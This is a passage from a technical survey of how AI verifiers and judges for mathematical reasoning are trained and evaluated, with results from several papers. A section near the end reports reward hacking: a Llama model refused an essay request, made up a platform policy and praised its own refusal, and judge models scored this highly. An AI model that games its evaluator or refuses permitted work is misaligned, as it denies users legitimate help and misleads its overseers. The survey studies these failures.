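The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. It uses $K = 32$ unless otherwise stated. According to Zheng and colleagues, many other verifiers compute the score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probability that the model gives to other words doesn't lower the score.

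One of the printed examples shows the effect of averaging over 32 rationales. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time went to editing. The proposed solution doesn't convert minutes to hours, so it divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12% instead of 20%. The generative verifier's average score was 0.25, about what it would be if 8 of the 32 rationales missed the mistake and the others caught it. A single rationale would then have had a one in four chance of missing it. The discriminative verifier gave the same solution 0.84. On the cable problem, the generative verifier's score of 0.0015 means that practically every rationale ended in a confident No.

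In the rationale printed for the cable problem, the verifier marks the price of the bundle as incorrect, writes "Expected Answer", and works out the right price. It had not been given an expected answer. It had learned the format from its training data and wrote its own reference solution as it checked.

A verifier can reach the right verdict with a faulty rationale. In one example, an ice cream parlor gives one free scoop for every two bought, and Erin has enough money to pay for four. The verifier's rationale correctly counts six scoops in total but then states that the answer is 4. The verifier still correctly rejects the proposed answer of 3, so a filter that checks only verdicts would have kept this rationale.

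### Small trained verifiers against a larger prompted judge

The verifiers were Google's open Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a prompted judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they considered more capable. The judge's prompt was nearly the same as the one used to write the training rationales, but it left out the reference solution. Gemini wrote 32 rationales per solution, so the trained verifiers had no advantage in the number of votes.

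All three trained verifiers were better than the prompted Gemini at choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. With the largest verifier, 93.4% of the problems were solved. The paper's summary compares this with 73%, which is Gemini's score with one solution per problem and no verifier. The 20-point difference is therefore the gain from choosing the best of 16 solutions, not the gain from using a trained verifier instead of a prompted one.

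The generative verifier had a small advantage over a discriminative verifier on these problems, matching its result with about 1.2 times fewer solutions. A variant that answered Yes or No without first writing a rationale did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. The benefit therefore comes mostly from writing the check, and expressing the score as the probability of a word adds little by itself.

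Writing the check mattered more on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues took verifiers trained only on GSM8K and had them choose among 32 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from MATH. The share solved rose from 28% with a single solution to 44.6%, above the result of voting. The generative verifier needed 6.4 times fewer solutions than the discriminative one here, so about five solutions were enough to match the other's result with 32. They also tested the verifiers on the mathematical parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, again choosing the best of 32:

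| Exam | One solution | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Either verifier is a large improvement on a single solution, and the rationales add another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder exams. A verifier trained only on grade-school arithmetic can't have learned what a typical mistake in abstract algebra looks like, but it can still redo a calculation.

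Voting can also be combined with checking by weighting each solution's vote by its verifier score. The answer with the highest total wins. On MATH, weighting by the generative verifier's scores needed 2.5 times fewer solutions than weighting by the discriminative verifier's scores to reach the same result. On GSM8K, the weighted vote raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%.

The largest improvement came on two toy tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words. For these tasks, a program could write perfect checks in place of a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on lists of two to four words and tested it on longer ones. Averaged over the two tasks, the share of problems solved rose from 5% with one solution to 45.3% when the verifier picked the best of 32. This is close to what perfect selection would achieve,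 which suggests that the method works very well when the written checks contain no errors, at least on tasks as mechanical as these.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Zhang and colleagues also trained the verifier without the reference solution. The 7-billion-parameter verifier then solved 87.8% of GSM8K problems with best-of-16, compared with 91.7% when the model writing its training rationales had seen a reference solution. Including the reference thus removed about a third of the failures. Both versions used the filter on the verdict, so the filter alone does not make up for the missing reference.

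Increasing the number of rationales per training solution from one to two to four also improved both single-verdict accuracy and best-of-16 results, by a few points at most. The paper suggests that each model-written rationale may contain errors, and that a verifier trained on several per solution is less likely to memorize the errors of any one. Training on more solutions per problem, up to 32, helped too.

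Adding solving data to the training mix improved the verifiers on every task, whether or not they wrote rationales, but too much of it made them worse. On GSM8K, a $\lambda$ of around 1/4 worked well. A model trained on both solving and verifying was also more likely to produce at least one correct solution in a given number of attempts than a model trained on correct solutions alone. That gain was larger on the toy tasks than on GSM8K, perhaps because the rationales for the toy tasks had no errors.

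### How a student can beat its teacher

The Gemma models learned from rationales written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, yet became better judges than Gemini. When Gemini wrote the training data, it had a reference solution, and a program used the known answers to discard every check that reached the wrong verdict. Gemini had neither the reference nor the filter when it was prompted as a judge. The Gemma models therefore learned from better checks than Gemini could reliably write unaided. The variety of rationales may also help, because errors that differ from one rationale to the next are harder to learn than the correct reasoning the rationales share.

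The reference can also lead the verifier to judge a solution by its ending. In one printed example, John was twice as old as Jim when a television series came out 20 years ago, and John is now 28, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The proposed solution mixes up past and present ages, sets up the equation $2x - 20 = 28$ and concludes that Jim is 44. The trained verifier works out the right answer, 24, but marks the faulty equation as correct and objects only to the last line. Its overall verdict is right, which is all that matters for best-of-N, but the same check would fail on a benchmark like *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first wrong step.

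Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, measured this problem. They had the open model Qwen3-32B check about 64,000 solutions step by step, and they compared several ways of turning its checks into training data for a smaller Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In one version the checker saw the right final answer. In another it saw no answer but checked each solution 16 times, and the training data kept a check that agreed with the majority on every step. They trained one set of verifiers to give only a verdict per step and another to explain each verdict as well. These are their F1 scores on *ProcessBench*:

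| How the training checks were made | Verdicts only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no answer shown | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Right answer shown to the checker | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 checks, no answer shown | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Showing the checker the correct answer helps here, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, but repeated checking helps slightly more and doesn't require knowing the answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer anchors the checker on the outcome, so it approves flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. They marked 788 steps by hand without looking at the model's labels. The majority of 16 checks matched their marks on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%.

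Their result doesn't contradict the older one, because the two setups differed. Their checker saw only the correct final answer, which shows that something is wrong but not where, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied a worked solution. *ProcessBench* also scores checkers on finding the exact step that is wrong, while best-of-N on GSM8K scores them on picking correct final answers, so a checker loses little there by relying on the outcome. Producing 16 checks also takes 16 times as much compute as producing one. Zhang and colleagues wrote several checks per solution with a worked reference, but they compared only the final verdicts. Neither study took a majority vote on each step across such checks, which might work better than either method.

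Training a solver carries a similar danger. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on solutions from a model that could see the answer with training on solutions from one that could not, keeping everything else the same. Solvers trained on the first kind scored 16.2 points lower on a MATH test. Filtering for correct answers couldn't catch the problem, because the harmful solutions all ended correctly. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it, and an instruction to derive it first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. A check can legitimately compare a solution with a reference to find the error, but a rationale that only states that the answer should be $34 teaches little to a verifier that will have to work out the $34 by itself.

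### What the comparison leaves open

The GSM8K result shows that a small trained verifier can beat a stronger prompted judge. It doesn't show how much training improves a given model, because the trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma has no prompted counterpart to compare it with. On the toy tasks, the prompted judge and the trained verifier started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma, but a model that small is a weak judge before training, and the training data came from a program that never makes a mistake.

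The trained verifiers also judged new solutions from the same model that wrote their training solutions, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They could learn its particular mistakes and writing style, while the prompted judge got no examples. The MMLU test shows that what they learned was not limited to grade-school problems, but it used the same solver. *Trust but Verify!* warns in general terms that a verifier trained on poor samples from one fixed solver may overfit to them.

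The 32 rationales may also have been combined differently. The paper describes the judge's score as the majority verdict and the trained verifier's score as an average probability. If the majority verdict was a plain Yes or No, many solutions to a problem would have tied for first place, and best-of-N would have had to choose among them arbitrarily. The prompted judge would then have looked worse than it was, for a reason unrelated to training. Finally, almost all the results are for best-of-N, so they don't show whether training made the verifier accept fewer wrong solutions, reject fewer correct ones or give more finely graded scores.

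### Later supervised recipes

Others soon adopted the method. Singhi and colleagues used it to fine-tune the verifiers in their compute comparison, and ThinkPRM trained a process verifier on rationales from a reasoning model. Much of the later work concerns which checks to include in the training data.

*Critique to Verify* (2025) keeps the reference and has a small instruction-tuned model write the critiques. The paper's reasons are that labels of right and wrong don't teach a verifier why a solution fails, and that critiques from the most powerful models are expensive. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a recipe for a model that checks machine-made scientific images, keeps a check in the training data only if its verdict is right and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, approves its explanation. This left 48,311 examples. *SAFE* (2026), which trains a verifier for questions that require several pieces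 of evidence, likewise found that verifying the training data produced a better verifier.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) still filters checks by their verdicts alone. The open model GPT-OSS-20B checks solutions from five reasoning models and is trained on those of its own checks whose verdicts agree with an answer-checking program. This is less risky than it would have been with Gemini 1.0 Pro. By the formula above, if a model checks 90% of solutions properly and guesses on the rest, only about 5% of the checks that pass the filter are guesses.

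The most ambitious of these recipes goes for scale and variety. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, assembled 2.5 million examples to train two evaluators called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The examples cover five tasks:

- choosing the better of two responses
- finding the wrong step in a solution
- judging a response with a reference answer
- judging a response without one
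- rating a response on a scale

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. For most of the rest, Xu and colleagues either sampled up to 20 responses per question from 12 models and graded them against known answers, or inserted errors into correct calls to software tools. The evaluators were therefore trained on mistakes from many models, whereas the mistakes in Zhang and colleagues' training data all came from Gemini.

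The 20-billion evaluator had no teacher. It started as GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote four checks for each example in a batch of 250,000. Xu and colleagues kept one check with a right verdict at random, dropped the example if there was none, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The improved model then wrote the checks for the next batch, which makes about ten rounds in all. They preferred this to a teacher because a teacher's text differs from what the student would write by itself. (The 8-billion evaluator did begin with a round of training on checks from a larger Qwen model.)

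Allowing four attempts per example weakens the filter when the right verdict is easy to guess. A model that picks at random between two responses will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time. The wrong step in a solution is much harder to guess. If a solution has eight steps and may also have no error, there are nine possible verdicts, and four random guesses include the right one only 38% of the time.

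Xu and colleagues removed the rationale from some of the surviving checks, 40% of the examples for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one, so that the loss on those examples depended only on the verdict. They also sorted each batch so that training began with the examples on which all four checks had been right. The smaller model scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* with this order and 53.4 with a random order, but the order made almost no difference to how well it chose between two responses.

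FARE also supplies the comparison that was missing from *Generative Verifiers*, the same model before and after training. On *ProcessBench*, GPT-OSS-20B went from 73.9 to 84.4, slightly above the 83.5 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and level with GPT-5 at 84.6. Xu and colleagues also had it choose the best of ten solutions by comparing them in pairs, writing a critique each time:

| Problems and solver | One solution | Prompted GPT-OSS-20B | Trained (FARE) | Perfect choice |
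|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 29.8% | 49.9% | 53.5% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| BigCodeBench (code), Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 39.3% | 41.2% | 56.8% |

The gain on MATH is very large, and the other two are small. On GSM8K there was little left to improve, but on code a perfect choice would still have added more than 15 points. The training data included responses to MATH problems. Xu and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with their tests, but the evaluator had still been trained on many problems of this kind.

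GPT-OSS-20B also ran at its lowest reasoning effort setting, both before and after training, because Xu and colleagues wanted a fast evaluator. A prompted judge given more reasoning effort might have closed some of the gap. When the trained evaluator skipped written reasoning, its *ProcessBench* score fell from 84.4 to 73.3, about where the untrained model had started, even though more than half of its training examples contained only a verdict. The smaller evaluator did no worse when it skipped the critique.

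## Training a verifier by rewarding correct verdicts

Xu and colleagues had a model write its own checks and trained it on those that ended in the right verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards such checks and also uses the ones that end in the wrong verdict, by making them less likely.

Most of the systems described here use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close relative. If the verifier writes $G$ checks of the same solution and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each check gets an advantage

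$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a check if the check's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose six of eight checks of a solution reach the right verdict and receive a reward of 1, while the other two receive 0. The six each get an advantage of about 0.58, and the other two each get about −1.73. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from that solution.

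A verifier trained by rewarding correct verdicts learns from its own text, which can work better than imitating other models' checks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, also tried fine-tuning on checks written by other models, but this made their verifier reason worse, probably because it picked up superficial habits of style. With reinforcement learning, the verifier learned the task and the output format in a few training steps.

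### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A rationale can run to thousands of tokens, but a reward based only on a Yes or No verdict carries at most one bit of information about it. If half of the solutions are correct, a guess earns the reward half the time. Rejections are the bigger problem, because any objection to a wrong solution, valid or not, leads to the right verdict. A verifier that rejected the cable solution described earlier because it objected to the $60 package would receive the same reward as one that identified the mispriced bundle.

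Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often models reach the right verdict for wrong or incomplete reasons. Experts marked 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and located the errors. Eleven language models then judged the proofs, and another model compared their reasons with the experts' notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave adequate reasons for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For valid proofs, checking the reasons made almost no difference to the scores.

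They also trained a verifier with and without a reward for its reasons, starting from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The first row below is the same model merely prompted, and each later row adds one change to the row above, except that the third replaces the reward of the second:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic-mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
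| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model stricter, so it rejected many valid proofs. Rewarding the reasons raised the score by 2.6 points, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 94 proofs. The largest gain came from adding 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. The expert-marked proofs were mostly wrong, which had pushed the verifier toward rejecting, and the repaired proofs corrected this. The resulting verifier scored well above a prompted GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6.

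Other designs tie the reward more strictly to both the verdict and the reasons. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward only if the verdict is right and a second model approves the written judgment. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match human reasons.

Another option is to reward judgments of single steps, if someone can supply the labels. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, got them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Claude models wrote proofs in which each step in ordinary language came with a formal version. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the first failure marked that step and all later ones as wrong. A second model call tried to weed out failures that concerned only the formal code. This gave 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation.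 The verifier reads only the ordinary language, and its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{verdict right})$$

For a flawed proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps labelled correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps labelled wrong. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier flags only the last, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 0.5 and the total reward is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$, whereas rewarding the verdict alone would have given the verifier the full reward.

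Before training, a prompted Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs. Training on Lean labels raised this to 74.7%, and the same training on human labels of shorter solutions raised it to 60.3%. But on *ProcessBench*, the Lean labels raised the score only from 74.3 to 74.9, while the human labels raised it to 83.0. The Lean labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps flagged for the two most common kinds of mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the noise mostly to correct steps whose formal version failed.

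### Heimdall

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) showed how well the plain verdict reward can work. They started with a reasoning model, which already writes long chains of thought, and gave it +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An open DeepSeek model wrote 16 solutions to each of the problems, which came from mathematics competitions, and a program labelled the solutions by their final answers.

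On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the verifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% before training, when it was in effect only a prompted model, to 94.5% after. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because Shi and Jin used this exam to choose the best version of the verifier. Taking the majority of many verdicts raised accuracy to about 97.5%, and to 96.0% on AIME 2025, which they didn't use to choose the verifier. OpenAI's o1-mini, a different model that they only prompted, scored 80.9% on AIME 2024 and 75.3% on AIME 2025.

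The verifier overtook o1-mini in fewer than 20 training steps. Such a fast gain probably came more from recalibration, or better use of existing skills, than from new mathematical knowledge. After this early gain, accuracy improved more slowly as the checks grew longer.

Shi and Jin removed every training problem whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. On such problems, a verifier can earn the full reward by judging how hard the problem looks, without finding any error. Training without this filter gave lower accuracy, and the gap widened over time. But the filter removes only the extreme cases. A problem with 15 right solutions out of 16 stays in, and a verifier that accepts all 16 is right 94% of the time. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem would remove this shortcut completely.

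The verifier was trained on one solver's solutions, but it was also about 90% accurate on solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it helped choose among 256 solutions to each problem, the system solved 83.3% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 70% for voting and 93.3% for perfect selection. This took 64 checks per solution, or over 16,000 per problem.

Shi and Jin also tested the verifier on ten olympiad proofs, a kind of task it wasn't trained on. It accepted both of the correct proofs and found problems in seven of the eight flawed ones. This is encouraging, but ten proofs are very few, and they included no geometry.

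### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs and began with human grades. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a set of 17,503, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps or errors got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the problems it found and then predict the score. If it predicted $s'$ and the true score was $s$, its reward was

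$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Partial credit gives more information than a Yes or No, but it rewards hedging. A prediction of 0.5 always earns at least half of the reward, and it is the verifier's best choice whenever neither 0 nor 1 has more than a 50% chance of being the true score.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 still gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier scores each report on whether the problems it lists are real and whether they justify the verifier's score for the proof. This report score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a third factor in the verifier's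 reward, so a report with only invented errors gets no reward.

Adding the third factor raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The baseline was a verifier trained without this factor, not a prompted model. The meta-verifier used in training also measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from reports that match its scoring without being better.

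The verifier's main purpose was to train a prover, a model that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the prover for both tasks:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, R_{\text{meta}}\right)$$

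Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the prover gave itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If that quality is perfect, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for reporting a failure than for hiding it, and a much higher reward still for fixing the proof. This encourages it to find and repair errors before it finishes.

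A better prover makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new training data. To avoid more grading by hand, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used votes from several meta-verification runs to check every reported problem. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no report was confirmed, it received 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. The risk is that a proof with an error the verifier never notices gets the label 1 and becomes part of the verifier's next training set.

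The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't rely on the verifier's own grading. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a prompted judge, so the results don't show how much of the system's success came from training the verifier.

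### ProofVerifier

Yang and colleagues returned to the two-way verdict for proofs and tried to make it reliable. They trained three open models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using about 20,000 labelled proofs.

To label each proof, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 judge it three times and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. They kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed and divided them into slices, each containing proofs that one model wrote with one prompting method for problems from one source. People checked a growing sample from each slice, and the slice was discarded if their agreement with the labels fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The other 12 failed even though the five judgments on each proof were unanimous, so language models often make the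 same mistakes. The audit took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for checking every proof.

Training on long checks with a two-way reward was unstable, partly because of how tokens were weighted. The usual form of GRPO gives every check the same total weight, so a token in a 200-token check counts nine times as much as one in an 1,800-token check. An alternative gives every token the same weight, so the longer of these two checks would have 90% of their combined weight.

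Both rules caused problems. Early in training, the verifier tended to accept proofs, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, which have to explain an error. The first rule reinforced the short acceptances until the verifier wrote almost nothing, although its reward still looked good. The second rule made its checks increasingly long and repetitive. Yang and colleagues combined the two, weighting the first at 60% and the second at 40%. In the example, this gives the short check 34% of the total weight and the long one 66%.

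The other cause was garbled text. A check full of loops and repeated phrases can still end in the right verdict, and rewarding such checks made them more common. In the runs they inspected, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs. They added a fluency judge, a DeepSeek model that cancels the reward when it finds these symptoms. The judge flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of the checks in the period they sampled. It doesn't assess the mathematics, so a fluent check with an invented error still earns the full reward.

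These are the accuracies before and after training. The first number in each pair belongs to the same model merely prompted:

| Parameters | Yang and colleagues' test | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

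The models are about equally good before training, but the larger ones gain more from it. On Yang and colleagues' own test, even the smallest trained verifier beats GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), which had helped to label its training data. The labels were better than any single judge's because all five judgments had to agree.

Yang and colleagues also report accuracy on the flawed proofs alone. Based on their figures, the smallest model still accepted about 43% of flawed proofs after training, down from about 56%, while it accepted about 90% of correct proofs both before and after. When they rewrote the test proofs in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article, the model's gains shrank to between 1.5 and 3.3 points.

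A verifier trained on narrow data can generalize poorly even when the labels are good. Another verifier, built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. It scored 82.0% on that corpus but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test, seven points below the model it was built from. One possible explanation is that it learned shortcuts like those Mahdavi and colleagues found in the corpus.

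### Training a solver against a judge

Supplying rewards is harder for a verifier than picking among finished solutions, because the solver adapts to the verifier. Judge A from the earlier examples accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, a solver that is right with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.4 + 0.4p$, so the solver's best strategy is still to be right more often.

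The result is different if the judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose again that judge A accepts 80% of correct solutions, 75% of persuasive wrong solutions and 5% of other wrong solutions. A solver that is right 30% of the time and otherwise makes plain mistakes earns an average reward of $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.275$. A solver that is always wrong but persuasive earns 0.75, so training will favor persuasion over correctness.

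Researchers call this reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates it in a language model whose reward rose during training while its correctness fell. Studies disagree about how much harm an imperfect verifier does. Some find it good enough, while others report complete collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that most of these results are consistent after accounting for the type of error.

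The most careful comparison of judges in this role concerns general instructions, such as requests for essays, rather than mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the 0-to-9 scores given by the open model GPT-OSS-120B as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict them. Ordinary judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. They were trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning. Each judge, ordinary or reasoning, then supplied the rewards for training other models to follow instructions.

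With the ordinary judges, the answering models eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger judge only delayed this. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose as well, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the higher scores did not mean the training had succeeded.

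A Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused to write a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to be successful. It cited a platform policy against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note that praised the refusal as correct. It then made up the text of the policy, which banned exactly what the user had asked for. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored this answer 9 out of 9. The Llama model used the same trick in all of the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues read, and several attempts to warn GPT-OSS-120B in its prompt failed. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it earned the Llama model a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

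Untrained Qwen3 judges, which Liu and colleagues only prompted to reason, improved the answering models very little. Judges trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage led to the same reward hacking as ordinary judges. Yang and colleagues had the opposite experience with imitation, although the tasks and models were different. The 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement score with GPT-OSS-120B was 85.1 out of 100 without imitation and 85.9 with it. Two judges that score almost the same on a fixed test can therefore have very different effects in training.

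In mathematics, a known final answer or a human grader can expose this kind of deception. Experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs and found most of them sound. Shao and colleagues also retrained their verifier on the prover's latest proofs, which should make any one trick less likely to keep working, but they did not test how much this helped.

### Whether learning to check also improves solving

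Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it better at checking reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems, and its accuracy on similar ones rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. But its score for labelling every step of a proof correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests the opposite direction. Three small Qwen2.5 models practiced either solving problems or judging their own solutions, with a reward only for the right verdict in the second case. Every batch for the judging practice had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table gives average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy at checking another model's solutions:

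| Parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, prompted only | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. The largest model used about 1,150 tokens per problem after training to check, compared with about 4,460 after training to solve. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, though, it solved only 11.7% after training to check, compared with 18.1% after training to solve.

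The comparison of solving scores doesn't include the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. The paper does give that baseline for the smallest model when its answers are chosen by a vote over many solutions. On MATH problems, that model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. Training to check therefore brought a modest gain of 3 points, compared with 2 points from training to solve. On checking, the lead of models trained to check over those trained to solve shrinks as the models grow, from 16 points for the smallest to less than one point for the largest.

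Alternating between the two kinds of practice led to higher average solving accuracy than practicing only solving for all three models, reaching 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. It takes extra computation, and the paper tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

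## What training changes in a judge

In most of the comparisons above, judges scored higher after training. They may have become better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones, but scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. A judge may have learned to follow the task, to give its verdict in the required form, or to finish before it runs out of tokens. It may also have become stricter or more lenient.

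The difference matters in practice because developers often have easier substitutes for training. They can rewrite the prompt, cut off a check that runs too long, or require more favorable verdicts before accepting a solution, but none of these changes gives a judge an ability it lacks.

A judge can become more accurate by getting stricter, without getting better at mathematics. Suppose a judge gives every correct solution a 0.9 probability of being right and every wrong one 0.7. If it accepts any solution that scores above 0.5, it accepts them all. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would eliminate its mistakes without improving its mathematical ability. A fair test therefore compares the trained judge with the untrained one, using the best prompt and threshold for the untrained judge.

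### How prompted judges fail

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted four open reasoning models to check, step by step, solutions to olympiad-level problems from *ProcessBench* and to end with a single Yes or No. Three were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The fourth was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

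Many of the checks contained no usable verdict. On the OlympiadBench problems, the smallest model failed to give one in 51% of its checks, the next two models in 18% and 13%, and QwQ in 8%. Sometimes a model ignored the proposed solution and solved the problem from scratch, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to how developers train such models. At other times it repeated itself endlessly, or tried one method of checking after another until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones were spread over all lengths, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000.

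A judge can even find the error and still fail. One solution tried to evaluate the continued fraction

$$x = 1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cdots}}}$$

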